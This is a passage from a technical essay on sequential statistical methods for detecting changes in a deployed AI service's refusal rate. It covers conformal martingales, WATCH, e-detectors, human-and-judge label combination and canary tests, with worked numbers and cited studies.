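The hours inside a block keep their order, so short-lived correlation is preserved except where two blocks meet. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.5 and halves with each further hour of separation, it is below 0.01 for hours seven apart, so 24-hour blocks are long enough. Shuffling single hours would destroy the correlation and make the threshold too low.

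Long blocks cause a different error, a threshold set too low. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) set bootstrap thresholds for CUSUM from the first 6,000 steps of each series. On independent simulated data, where block length should not matter, 4% of runs had a false alarm with blocks of 1 step, 34% with blocks of 96 and 62% with blocks of 500. A history of 6,000 steps contains only 12 separate blocks of 500, too few to show how far the total can climb by chance. A month of hourly data contains only 30 day-long blocks, so an operator should test a bootstrap threshold on simulated data before relying on it.

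The resampled history must also contain the kind of traffic that the monitor will see. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts. The detector compared a window of recent scores with a fixed reference sample. Leong ran the detector on 50 streams with no change, recorded the detector's highest value on each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values.

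In the main test, the same procedure gave false alarm rates from 2.0% to 9.5% across four classifiers. A high percentile estimated from only 50 values is noisy, but Leong did not test whether that explains the spread. A further test on one classifier mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalculating the limit from representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

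### Betting on small p-values

Like the 132 rule, a limit on single p-values does not use evidence from earlier hours. A conformal test martingale accumulates this evidence through imaginary bets. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each hour, before seeing the p-value p, the bettor chooses a nonnegative betting function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The wealth is then multiplied by f(p). *Betting on Moments* (2026) sets out a theorem that exchangeability makes the p-values independent and uniform between 0 and 1 if each finished hour joins the history and ties are broken at random. Every bet then multiplies the wealth by 1 on average, so growing wealth is evidence against exchangeability.

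A simple bet on small p-values is f(p) = 0.5/√p. It doubles the wealth at p = 0.0625 and halves it at p = 1. Here it is on the six invented hours that we used for CUSUM, with a change at the start of hour 4 and p-values from about 720 past hours:

| Hour | Refusals | p-value | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 118 | 0.044 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
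| 4 | 127 | 0.0069 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 121 | 0.025 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 6 | 129 | 0.0041 | 7.8 | 136 |

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, where c is the wealth that triggers the alarm. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches c. In a fair game, the expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. The bettor has at least c if the wealth ever reaches c, so c times the chance of reaching it is at most 1. A threshold of 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. In the table, the wealth passes 20 in hour 6.

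This guarantee is much stricter than an average run length of 720 hours, and it delays detection for an operator who would accept a false alarm every month. In ordinary hours, this bet loses about 18% of the wealth per hour in the long run. After 30 quiet days, the wealth would be about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a rise to 130 refusals an hour would take more than four days to bring it up to 20. Detectors that keep restarting the bet, such as e-detectors, avoid this loss and guarantee an average run length instead.

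### Why a daily cycle raises an alarm

If hourly counts are exchangeable, swapping any two of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every hour must have the same mean. Even a harmless daily cycle violates exchangeability because it gives different hours different means.

A bettor can profit from the daily cycle. Suppose the refusal rate on the invented service moves smoothly between 0.7% and 1.3% each day, and the operator ranks raw counts. In the busier half of the day, the bettor multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if p is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise, and in the other half does the reverse. These bets are fair under exchangeability, but here they win about 91% of the time. The wealth passes 20 in about ten hours and grows more than a thousandfold a day. The alarm is correct, because the hours are not exchangeable, but it doesn't help an operator who already knew that the rate differs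 between afternoon and night.

Ranking residuals helps only to the extent that the baseline model is accurate. If the model leaves a swing in the residuals of just 5 refusals above and below the average, a bettor with smaller stakes can still reach 20 in about four days.

Real data can set off these detectors for other reasons. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal martingale to monitor the errors of forecasting models on five public data series, including weather and road traffic. The martingale raised an alarm in all 135 runs on data they had not corrupted, but in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable simulated data. The 135 runs reuse the same five series, which may contain real drift, so they aren't 135 independent false alarms. Han and Qu attribute the result to the series of scores rather than to how they built the detector, but they don't identify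 a daily cycle as the cause.

Han and colleagues found that overlapping forecasts alone can cause false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. In a simulation with no change, the martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the forecasts had independent errors, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. A dashboard that updates a 24-hour refusal total every hour has the same problem, because successive totals share 23 hours of data. Ranking only non-overlapping totals removes this source of dependence.

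Their results also support keeping a frozen baseline. After a lasting change, the errors of a frozen forecasting model stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level. A model that kept learning adapted within one forecast length, which hid the change from its monitor.

### Weighting the past to allow for expected shifts

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) propose WATCH, a method that is meant to tolerate harmless changes in the inputs. It gives more weight to past observations that resemble current traffic, whereas an ordinary conformal p-value weights all past observations equally.

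In the earlier example, the user group with the higher refusal rate grew from 1,000 to 2,000 requests an hour, and the other shrank from 9,000 to 8,000. Weighting past requests from the growing group by 2 and those from the shrinking group by 8/9 raises the expected total from 100 refusals to 150, which matches the new traffic. A martingale built on these weights is not expected to grow unless the refusal rate changes within a group.

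WATCH estimates the weights from the data. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, and when that martingale detects a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. If only the input martingale grows, the shift is probably harmless. If both grow, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale grows, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For refusals, that would mean the model now treats the same requests differently.

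Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables of medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials, and on digitally corrupted images. In one test on the medical data, a harmless shift began after 500 of 3,000 observations, and the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. On images with increasing brightness corruption, WATCH raised no alarm until the corruption went from moderate to severe.

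The comparison for harmful shifts is between WATCH and methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often a model's prediction intervals miss the true outcome. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two columns are for alarms set to have a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for alarms set to run for an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

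| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Tracking misses, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Tracking misses, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects changes more than three times as fast under the 1% limit. Its advantage is smaller under the average run length, and it has no advantage on bike rentals. Ordinary martingales are about as fast as WATCH in both comparisons, so WATCH's weights reduce needless alarms but don't speed up detection.

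These delays will not apply to refusals, because each request gives very little evidence of a rise from 1% to 1.3%. Even an ideal bet would need about 11,000 requests, or just over an hour of traffic, to reach a threshold of 100. With hourly totals, WATCH would need at least 12 hours to reach that threshold, because its bets multiply the wealth by at most 1.5 per observation.

Prinster and colleagues report that earlier versions of their main theorem omitted a necessary assumption, a gap they found while using Claude Opus 5 to review the paper. The assumption is that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, but event counts can violate the assumption. When a script keeps retrying for several hours, the most recent hour predicts the next one better than older hours do, so the order matters. WATCH can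 adjust for a new mix of users, but not for such bursts.

In an independent test, Han and colleagues ran WATCH on 180 saved series of forecast errors that they had not corrupted. At a 5% false alarm level, at most 9 should have crossed the threshold by chance if the assumptions held, but all 180 did. In 141 of them, WATCH raised the alarm before it had started to adjust its weights. Once it did, the classifier could distinguish old inputs from new almost perfectly on three of the five datasets, which left nearly all the weight on a single past observation. Han and colleagues chose the input features themselves and caution that other configurations might do better.

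Leong had the same problem with a related weighting method. For three of four safety classifiers, old and new inputs were so easy to separate that every past observation received the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions helped in both cases Leong tried. After a shift to jailbreak prompts, for example, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the right answer rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. An operator would probably do better to weight by a few coarse features, such as customer type and language, than by a detailed representation of each prompt.

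### The case for scheduled hypothesis tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for a more traditional approach. They propose comparing data from before and after deployment with two-sample hypothesis tests, which test whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. One test is for a change in the data, and another is for a fall in the model's performance of more than a set margin. They cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They cover predictive models but not language models.

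Their main objection to conformal monitoring is that exchangeability is easily violated, because hospital data are correlated over time, within sites and between treatments. They also say that it reacts only after performance has degraded, cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in the relationship between symptoms and disease, and doesn't identify the patients affected. They say that Bayesian change-point detection, which keeps updating a probability for each possible time since the last change, needs well-calibrated prior probabilities, requires a lot of computation when there are many variables, and shows when a change happened but not where.

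The objection to exchangeability is sound, but it also applies to the tests that Dolin and colleagues prefer. They note that every test on their list assumes independent, identically distributed data, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The tests require this only within each period, but a daily cycle or a burst of retries violates it there too. Suppose an operator uses a 5% test to compare average hourly refusals in two months, and the correlation between hourly counts is 0.5 for neighbouring hours and halves with each further hour. The false alarm rate is then about 26%, not 5%.

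The other objections to conformal methods are weaker. The two martingales in WATCH are designed to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and they did so in tests on the medical data. A martingale can also respond to unusual scores before anyone has measured a drop in performance. It needs outcomes, which are expensive to obtain in medicine, but an operator who counts refusals already labels the outcomes. Finding the affected group remains a problem for both approaches, and Dolin and colleagues list it as an open problem for theirs.

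Their case against Bayesian methods also depends on the setting. For a single series of Poisson counts, the calculation takes little compute, and with 72,000 refusals in a month, the prior on the refusal rate has little effect. The operator still has to choose how often to expect a change, and that choice affects how quickly the alarm goes off.

This choice depends more on how often the operator looks at the data. A two-sample test suits a quarterly review that compares two periods fixed in advance, provided the operator allows for correlation. Repeating the test every hour would bring back the false alarms of the hourly 5% test.

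## Sequential detectors that assume no count distribution

Conformal detectors bet on the rank of each hour among past hours, so they need a history of exchangeable hours. An operator who can state an upper limit for the normal refusal rate can bet on the refusals directly, without that history.

### Betting on single requests

Let x be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the highest refusal rate that counts as normal, 1% on the invented service. Before each request, an imaginary bettor chooses a stake b. The outcome then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

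1 + b(x − m).

The stake can be anything from 0 to 1/m, which is 100 here, so the wealth never becomes negative. If the conditional mean of x, its average given everything seen so far, is at most m, then x − m is zero or less on average, and the average multiplier is at most 1. This holds even if requests are dependent or have different chances of refusal. It also holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, such as a score from a model judge. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) credits Shafer and Vovk with popularising the idea of measuring evidence by how much a bettor could win at odds that are fair if nothing has changed.

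With a stake of 0.303, a refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and any other outcome multiplies it by 0.99697. These factors are the ratios 1.3%/1% and 98.7%/99%, so the bet is the likelihood ratio for a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 1.3%. If requests are independent, the bet accumulates about 4.15 nats of evidence per hour after such a rise (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), compared with 4.11 for the Poisson CUSUM, so dropping the Poisson assumption loses no evidence here.

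The limit m can change from hour to hour, as long as the operator sets it in advance. It could come from a count regression, which would let it follow a predictable daily cycle even though such a cycle breaks exchangeability. The limit has to hold all the time, so a cautious operator will set it slightly above the expected normal rate. If the true normal rate is 1%, raising m from 1% to 1.05% reduces the evidence for a rise to 1.3% from 4.15 to 2.8 nats an hour.

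### From a bet to an e-detector

Like the conformal bettor, this one loses wealth in normal hours, here about 3.8 nats an hour. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by bringing in a new bettor with one dollar at every update. The detector can then follow the bettors' wealth in two ways. The Shiryaev–Roberts form, named after two statisticians, adds up the wealth of all bettors:

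new total = multiplier × (old total + 1).

The CUSUM form follows only the richest bettor:

new value = multiplier × max(old value, 1).

The operator chooses a small number α and raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. The average run length is then at least 1/α updates. To see why, suppose nothing has changed and the first alarm comes at update T. One bettor has started at each update, so there are T of them. No bet is favourable, so whatever happened before a bettor started, that bettor's expected wealth at the alarm is at most the initial dollar. The expected total wealth at the alarm is therefore at most the average of T. But the total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average of T must be at least 1/α. The CUSUM form uses only the richest bettor's wealth, which never exceeds the total, so it never raises an alarm earlier and has the same guarantee.

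### Updating by request or by hour

The guarantee is measured in updates, so the threshold depends on how often the detector updates. An operator who wants 720 hours between false alarms and updates once an hour can set the threshold at 720. A new bettor then starts each hour, and the hour's multiplier is the product of the multipliers for its 10,000 requests. With an update after every request, 720 hours contain 7.2 million updates, so the threshold has to be 7.2 million. A threshold of 720 would guarantee only 720 requests between false alarms, or about four minutes. The Shiryaev–Roberts total would reach 720 about every five minutes, because each request adds another dollar.

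The table shows approximate results for the invented service, assuming independent requests and a stake tuned to 1.3%. The delays are for a change that comes when the score is at its lowest.

| Form | Update | Threshold | Actual average run length | Delay, rise to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Every hour | 720 | over 4,000 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Every hour | 720 | about 3,500 hours | 2.3 hours or less |
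| CUSUM | Every request | 7.2 million | about 2 million hours | 3.6 hours |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Every request | 7.2 million | about 790 hours | 1.8 hours |

All four detectors have the same guarantee, but the CUSUM form with updates by request has a threshold far higher than the guarantee requires, and takes twice as long to raise an alarm as the Shiryaev–Roberts form. An operator could lower the threshold by simulating normal traffic, but the simulation would need a model of that traffic, which the method was meant to avoid. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when no such model is available. It takes 1.8 hours to raise an alarm, only slightly longer than the 1.7 hours or so that a CUSUM with an exact threshold would take if it checked every request.

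### Mixing several stakes

So far we have assumed the bettor knows how large the rise will be. The next table shows what happens when the stake is wrong. Each entry is the average hourly change in the logarithm of a bettor's wealth, in nats.

| Stake tuned to | True rate 1% | 1.05% | 1.3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05% | −0.12 | +0.12 | +1.36 | +4.8 |
| 1.3% | −3.8 | −2.5 | +4.15 | +22.7 |
| 2% | −31 | −28 | −10 | +39 |

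When the rate has risen, a stake that is too small still makes money, but more slowly, while one that is much too large loses money. A bettor who sizes the stake for a doubling of the rate would therefore miss a rise to 1.3%.

Running all three detectors and averaging their scores solves this problem. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same. The average reaches the threshold by the time any one score reaches three times the threshold, which takes log(3), or 1.1 nats, more evidence than running that detector alone. Collecting this extra evidence takes about 15 minutes if the rate rises to 1.3% and about nine hours if it rises to 1.05%.

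Taking the largest score instead of the average would be faster, but Shin and colleagues warn that the result may not be an e-detector. Poisson-FOCuS needs simulation to find its threshold for the same reason. If the operator doesn't know how small the change might be, the e-detector can add smaller stakes over time, and the number of stakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

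### Basketball games and simulated data

Shin and colleagues tested their detectors on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. They assumed that the team's chance of winning each game, given all earlier games, was at most 49% before the change, and looked for a rise to 51% or more. They set the threshold at 1,000 games, about twelve seasons, and mixed 69 stakes. Both forms of the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season.

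They repeated the test with the points difference in each game, assuming only that no team would win by more than 80 points. The Shiryaev–Roberts form raised its alarm in March 2015, and the CUSUM form, with the same threshold, raised its alarm eleven months later, in February 2016. This is thin evidence for the method because it covers only one team with a well-known turning point, but it shows how a conservative threshold can delay an alarm on real data.

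Their simulation is more informative about detection speed. The chance of yes in a series of independent yes-or-no outcomes rose from 50% to 60%, and the target average run length was 500 observations. The best possible competitor was a CUSUM that was given the 60% in advance and had an exact threshold. Its worst average delay over six possible change times was 91 observations, compared with 124 for a generalised likelihood ratio test with an exact threshold. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new chance, and it used the guaranteed threshold of 500 without tuning. Its delays were still close to those of the ideal CUSUM, and shorter when the change came late.

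Shin and colleagues think the Shiryaev–Roberts form does better on late changes because it adds up its bets instead of keeping only the best one, so the total has had longer to grow by the time of the change. But the simulated outcomes were independent, so the test doesn't show how the detector behaves with dependent data, where it is supposed to be more robust than a Poisson CUSUM.

### Why retries break the guarantee

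The guarantee holds without independence, but only if the chance of refusal stays below m after every possible history. When a user resends a prompt that was just refused, the chance of another refusal is much higher than 1%. The conditional mean then exceeds m, even if the average refusal rate doesn't.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the client software sends every request twice and gets the same answer both times. One pair in 100 consists of two refusals and the other 99 contain none, so the refusal rate is exactly 1%. With the stake tuned to 1.3%, the average multiplier for a pair is

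0.01 × 1.3² + 0.99 × 0.99697² = 1.0009.

The expected multiplier on a bettor's wealth should be at most 1 for each pair. Here it exceeds 1, and the excess compounds over the 5,000 pairs in an hour, so the bettor's expected wealth grows 94-fold even when nothing is wrong.

False alarms become more frequent as a result. With hourly updates, the CUSUM form is almost the same detector as the Poisson CUSUM with a threshold of 25.1 refusals, so when refusals come in bursts of five, it also gives a false alarm about every 19 hours. The e-detector's guarantee of 720 hours between false alarms doesn't require a specific count distribution, but retried requests violate its assumption for the same reason they violate the Poisson assumption.

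### Betting on users or blocks

One remedy is to bet once per user or task instead of once per request. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) does this for online experiments, updating the analysis only after a cluster of observations, such as everything from one user, is complete. Outcomes within a cluster may depend on each other in any way, but the clusters must be independent.

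In the example with bursts of five, the operator would count 20 refused tasks an hour instead of 100 refusals. A 30% rise then gives about 0.82 nats an hour, a fifth of the earlier figure. With a threshold of 720, the delay is approximately log(720)/0.82, or eight hours.

The hard part is knowing when a cluster is complete, because a user may return after the monitor has closed their cluster. Lindon's method for general clustered data also has only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit of many clusters. This suits an experiment with thousands of users better than an e-detector, which starts a new bet at every update. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) discusses the same problem for correlated benchmark questions and concludes that blocked or clustered versions of these tests still need separate development.

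An operator who can't identify users can bet on blocks of time instead. The outcome x is then the refusal rate for an hour, and the requests within that hour can depend on each other in any way. At the largest allowed stake, 100, the multiplier is the hour's refusal rate divided by 1%, so an hour with 130 refusals in 10,000 requests multiplies the wealth by 1.3.

Detection is slow. After a rise to 1.3%, with bursts of five, the wealth grows by about 0.24 nats an hour, and the approximate delay is 27 hours. This is because the operator has assumed so little that the bet must also be fair for a service that refuses everything in one hour out of 100 and nothing in the other 99, which has the same average rate of 1%. The operator can bet more if the service is known to be steadier. For example, if the normal hourly rate never falls below 0.5%, the largest safe stake doubles to 200.

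Hourly blocks also don't help with a script that keeps retrying for six hours, because one bad hour is likely to be followed by another. Daily blocks would mostly solve that, but with a threshold of 30 days the delay becomes about 13 days. I'd start with tasks or users where the log identifies them, and use blocks of time otherwise.

### Detecting a change without a preset baseline

An e-detector of this kind needs the operator to supply m. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove that requirement. Their detector runs a separate Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector against every possible constant rate and reports the lowest score, so it raises an alarm only when no single rate fits the whole history. Because it bets on changes in both directions, it also detects decreases in the rate.

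If nothing has changed, one of the candidate rates is the true one, and the lowest score can't exceed the score against that rate. The average run length is therefore at least the threshold, as before.

Learning the baseline from the data takes time and makes early changes hard or impossible to detect. If the refusal rate was already 1.3% when monitoring began, the detector will treat 1.3% as normal. The rate also has to be constant before the change, so an operator would first have to remove the daily cycle. The exact versions also do more work at every update as the history grows, which is fine for hourly data but not for millions of requests.

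Saha and Ramdas compared their detector with an earlier one that repeatedly starts new confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to stay valid under continuous checking. The data were normally distributed, the mean shifted after 500 observations, and the threshold was 1,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for the older method. For a shift of two standard deviations, it was 5.2 compared with 6.3. Both shifts are large compared with a rise to 105 refusals on the invented service, which is half a standard deviation of an hourly count. A rise to 130 refusals is three standard deviations.

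A second set of simulations used outcomes between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and tested them against a known normal mean of 0.3. The detector took a median of 153 observations to reach a threshold of 100,000 when outcomes were yes-or-no, but only 28 when they clustered closely around 0.5. The bets therefore adapt to less variable outcomes, even though the variance isn't specified in advance. When the detector instead estimated the normal mean from about 3,500 earlier yes-or-no observations, the median delay roughly doubled to 314. Part of that increase may be because the test used a simplified, conservative version of the detector.

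For dependent data, Saha and Ramdas also give a version in which the chance of a yes depends on whether the previous outcome was a yes. One refusal can then make the next more likely without setting off an alarm, as long as the pattern stays the same. An operator would have to apply this version to each user's requests separately, because on a busy service the previous request usually comes from somebody else. Saha and Ramdas prove its guarantees but report no experiments with it.

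### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

All of these detectors assume the labels are correct, so a judge that becomes stricter will set them off. Human labels are more trustworthy but expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of human labels with many machine labels.

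At each step, people check a random sample of outputs, and the judge labels both those and a larger unchecked set. The estimated event rate is

human rate on checked outputs + η × (judge's rate on unchecked outputs − judge's rate on checked outputs),

where η is the weight given to the judge. Suppose people find violations in 2% of the checked outputs, while the judge flags 12% of the checked outputs and 13% of the unchecked ones. With η = 1, the estimate is 2% + 13% − 12%, or 3%. The judge flags far too much, but it does so equally in both sets, so the error cancels on average. If an update makes the judge stricter, both of its rates rise together and the estimate stays unbiased. The Rogan–Gladen correction with last month's error rates would instead show a rise in violations.

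The method sets η using only earlier steps, since choosing it from the current data could bias the estimate. The method gives the judge more weight when the judge's labels have recently agreed well with human labels.

The alarm uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each update, that all contain the true value with a stated probability such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a single look. One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible rate, starting each bet with $1, and keep the rates for which the bettor's money has never reached $20. Zhang and colleagues use a related bound on the average rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when the lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

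The guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, not the average run length, and it holds however bad the judge is. Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free, but they assume that outputs are independent draws from each step's traffic, so retries in a batch would be a problem here too.

In the language-model test, a small model answered questions that became harder after step 200. At each step the monitor received one human-labelled answer and 15 machine-labelled ones. The true error rate passed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised its alarm at about step 530, and the combined monitor at about step 500. The alarm came earlier when a better model labelled the answers, on average at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In an image-classification test with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit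 at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, the human-only monitor at about step 800, and a monitor without human labels raised none.

Machine labels therefore saved some time in both tests, but every monitor was slow, probably largely because the running average dilutes a new problem with all the good data before it. If the invented service ran normally for 720 hours and refusals then rose to 1.3%, the running average would need another 720 hours to reach 1.15%. An e-detector avoids this dilution because it keeps starting new bets.

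glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library that implements the method, shows the same trade-off on simulated data. Each week a judge labelled 100 conversations and people labelled 20 of them. The true hallucination rate was 28%, and the alarm limit was 30%. Over 50 weeks without any change, a fresh confidence interval each week gave four false alarms and the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The monitor waited until week 38. By the tutorial's own settings, the weekly rate had passed 30% in week 18 and had reached about 55% by the time of the alarm.

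For rare events, the judge also has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 1% of outputs are violations, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 12% of harmless outputs. The best η is then about 0.07, and even unlimited machine labels reduce the variance of the human estimate by only about 5%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the reduction is about 42%. Zhang and colleagues show that giving the judge any weight widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the confidence bound. With the first judge, an operator might well get an earlier alarm from the human labels alone.

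## Comparison with a simultaneous control or fixed prompts

Every detector so far needs a normal refusal rate, which the operator supplies or estimates from past data. That rate can change for harmless reasons. Two experimental designs remove this variation instead of modelling it. In a canary release, the operator sends a small share of live traffic to a new version and the rest to the old one, so both versions receive requests from the same mix of users at the same time. In a fixed-prompt test, the operator repeatedly sends the model the same prompts, so the input can't change.

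### Why a shared cycle cancels

If a news story doubles refusals at 3 p.m., it doubles them on both versions, so the canary's share of all refusals stays the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) presents a test based on this idea that needs no model of the daily cycle. The paper borrows an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which two guns fire at a target at the same moment in gusty wind. The wind changes the chance of a hit from shot to shot but affects both guns equally, so the operator can still compare their hits.

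Let s be the canary's share of traffic, a the old version's refusal rate and b the canary's. Let c(t) stand for everything that affects both versions at time t, such as traffic and the hour of the day. Refusals then arrive at these speeds:

old version: (1 − s) × a × c(t)

canary: s × b × c(t)

In a very short interval, the chance of a refusal from each version is proportional to its speed. If a refusal has just arrived, the chance that it came from the canary is therefore

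s × b × c(t) / [(1 − s) × a × c(t) + s × b × c(t)] = s × b / [(1 − s) × a + s × b].

The factor c(t) appears in every term and cancels. If refusals are also independent of earlier ones, the version each refusal comes from is like an independent coin toss with fixed odds, even though refusals are more frequent in the afternoon than at night.

### Betting on which version refuses next

With an even split and equally good versions, each refusal has a 50% chance of coming from the canary. The test bets against those odds, much like the betting tests described earlier. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and estimates the chance that the next refusal will come from the canary as

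(canary refusals so far + 1) / (all refusals so far + 2).

When the refusal arrives, the bettor multiplies the wealth by the estimated chance for the version it came from, divided by 50%. If 60 of the first 100 refusals came from the canary, the estimate is 61/102, or 59.8%. Another canary refusal then multiplies the wealth by 1.196, and a refusal from the old version by 0.804. The two multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair when the versions are equal, and raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

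The order of the refusals doesn't affect the final wealth. For an even split, the formula that Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give for this test reduces to

wealth = 2^(x + y) × x! × y! / (x + y + 1)!,

where x and y are the numbers of refusals from the two versions.

On the invented service, suppose the old version refuses 1.0% of requests and the canary 1.3%. Each handles 5,000 requests an hour, so they produce 50 and 65 refusals, and the canary accounts for 56.5% of the total. A bettor who knew that figure in advance would gain an average of

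0.565 × log(0.565 / 0.5) + 0.435 × log(0.435 / 0.5) = 0.0085 nats

per refusal. A wealth of 20 takes log(20), or 3.0 nats, which means about 350 refusals, or three hours.

The real bettor has to learn the 56.5% as refusals arrive, which roughly doubles the time. The test needs about 600 to 700 refusals, or about six hours. By then, the typical counts are 300 and 390, and the wealth is about 17. An operator who expects small differences can start the bettor with a guess closer to even odds. Starting as if each version had already produced 100 refusals reduces the number needed to a little over 500. Lindon and Malek note that the false alarm limit holds whatever the starting guess.

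The canary test needs no baseline, but it accumulates evidence more slowly. If the whole service moved to the new version and the operator knew the old rate exactly, the Poisson CUSUM would gain 4.11 nats an hour. The canary test gains at most 0.98 nats an hour, because half the traffic still goes to the old version and the test must estimate that version's rate from it. However, any change can only have happened when the canary started, so the bettor doesn't have to keep restarting.

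Most operators would not send half their traffic to an untested version. The next table shows how a smaller canary affects detection on the invented service, not counting the extra data needed to learn the effect. The last column counts the additional refusals that the worse version causes before the alarm.

| Canary's share | Refusals needed, both versions | Time | Additional refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
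| 50% | 350 | 3 hours | 46 |
| 10% | 840 | 8 hours | 25 |
| 1% | 7,400 | 74 hours | 22 |

Reducing the canary's share of traffic from 50% to 10% roughly halves the harm, but reducing it to 1% barely lowers the harm further because the test takes nine times as long. A very small canary makes more sense for a fault much worse than a 30% rise in refusals.

### What the canary test assumes

The cancellation works only if the same c(t) applies to both versions, which random assignment ensures. In an earlier example, most users had a 0.5% chance of refusal and a smaller group had 5.5%. If that group sends 12% of the canary's requests but only 8% of the old version's, the refusal rates are 1.1% and 0.9% even though the models are identical. Such an imbalance could easily arise if the operator starts the canary in one region or with staff accounts.

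Lindon and Malek use the same kind of bet to check how users are assigned to groups. In their example, a system should assign 10%, 40% and 50% of users to three groups, but a bug makes it assign 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detects the mismatch after 144 users. It only counts the users in each group, so it would not detect wrong assignments that leave the group sizes correct.

Retries violate the assumption that refusals are independent. Suppose two equally good versions produce 1,000 refusals in ten hours, in 200 bursts of five. The chance that the wealth is above 20 at the end is about 10%, already twice the 5% limit that should hold for the entire test. Counting each refused task once, as with the other betting tests, solves this if the tasks are independent.

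The assumption that the new version multiplies the rate by a constant is less important. The false alarm limit holds without it, because two identical versions have a ratio of 1 at every hour. Lindon and Kallus prove that, for independent events, the test eventually detects any lasting difference between the two long-run average rates, even if the ratio varies. It could miss a canary that is worse by day and better by night by the same amount. The constant ratio matters when the operator wants to estimate the size of the effect. If a new filter adds 0.3 percentage points at all hours, the ratio is 1.43 when the normal rate is 0.7% and 1.23 when it is 1.3%, so no single ratio is correct for both hours.

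A sign-up experiment at Netflix shows why a constant ratio is still a better assumption than constant rates. Lindon and Malek first assumed that each version of the sign-up page had a fixed success rate. Their confidence intervals should all have contained that rate, but they had no value in common. When they assumed only a fixed ratio between the rates, the contradiction disappeared, and the test could have identified the better version in about one week instead of nine.

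They also report a canary in which a bug would have affected about 60% of devices. Fewer videos started successfully on the new version, and the test detected this in less than a second. Lindon and Kallus describe another release, in which a bug crashed playback and a closely related test detected the rise in customer support calls almost immediately. Both are single successes with large faults, and neither report includes a false alarm rate in production. An AI service with 100 refusals an hour can't match those speeds, because the first refusal takes 36 seconds to arrive on average.

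### Netflix's tests of whole distributions

A release can also do harm without changing how often an event occurs. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives the example of the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay can stay the same while the longest delays, which affect users with slow connections most, get longer.

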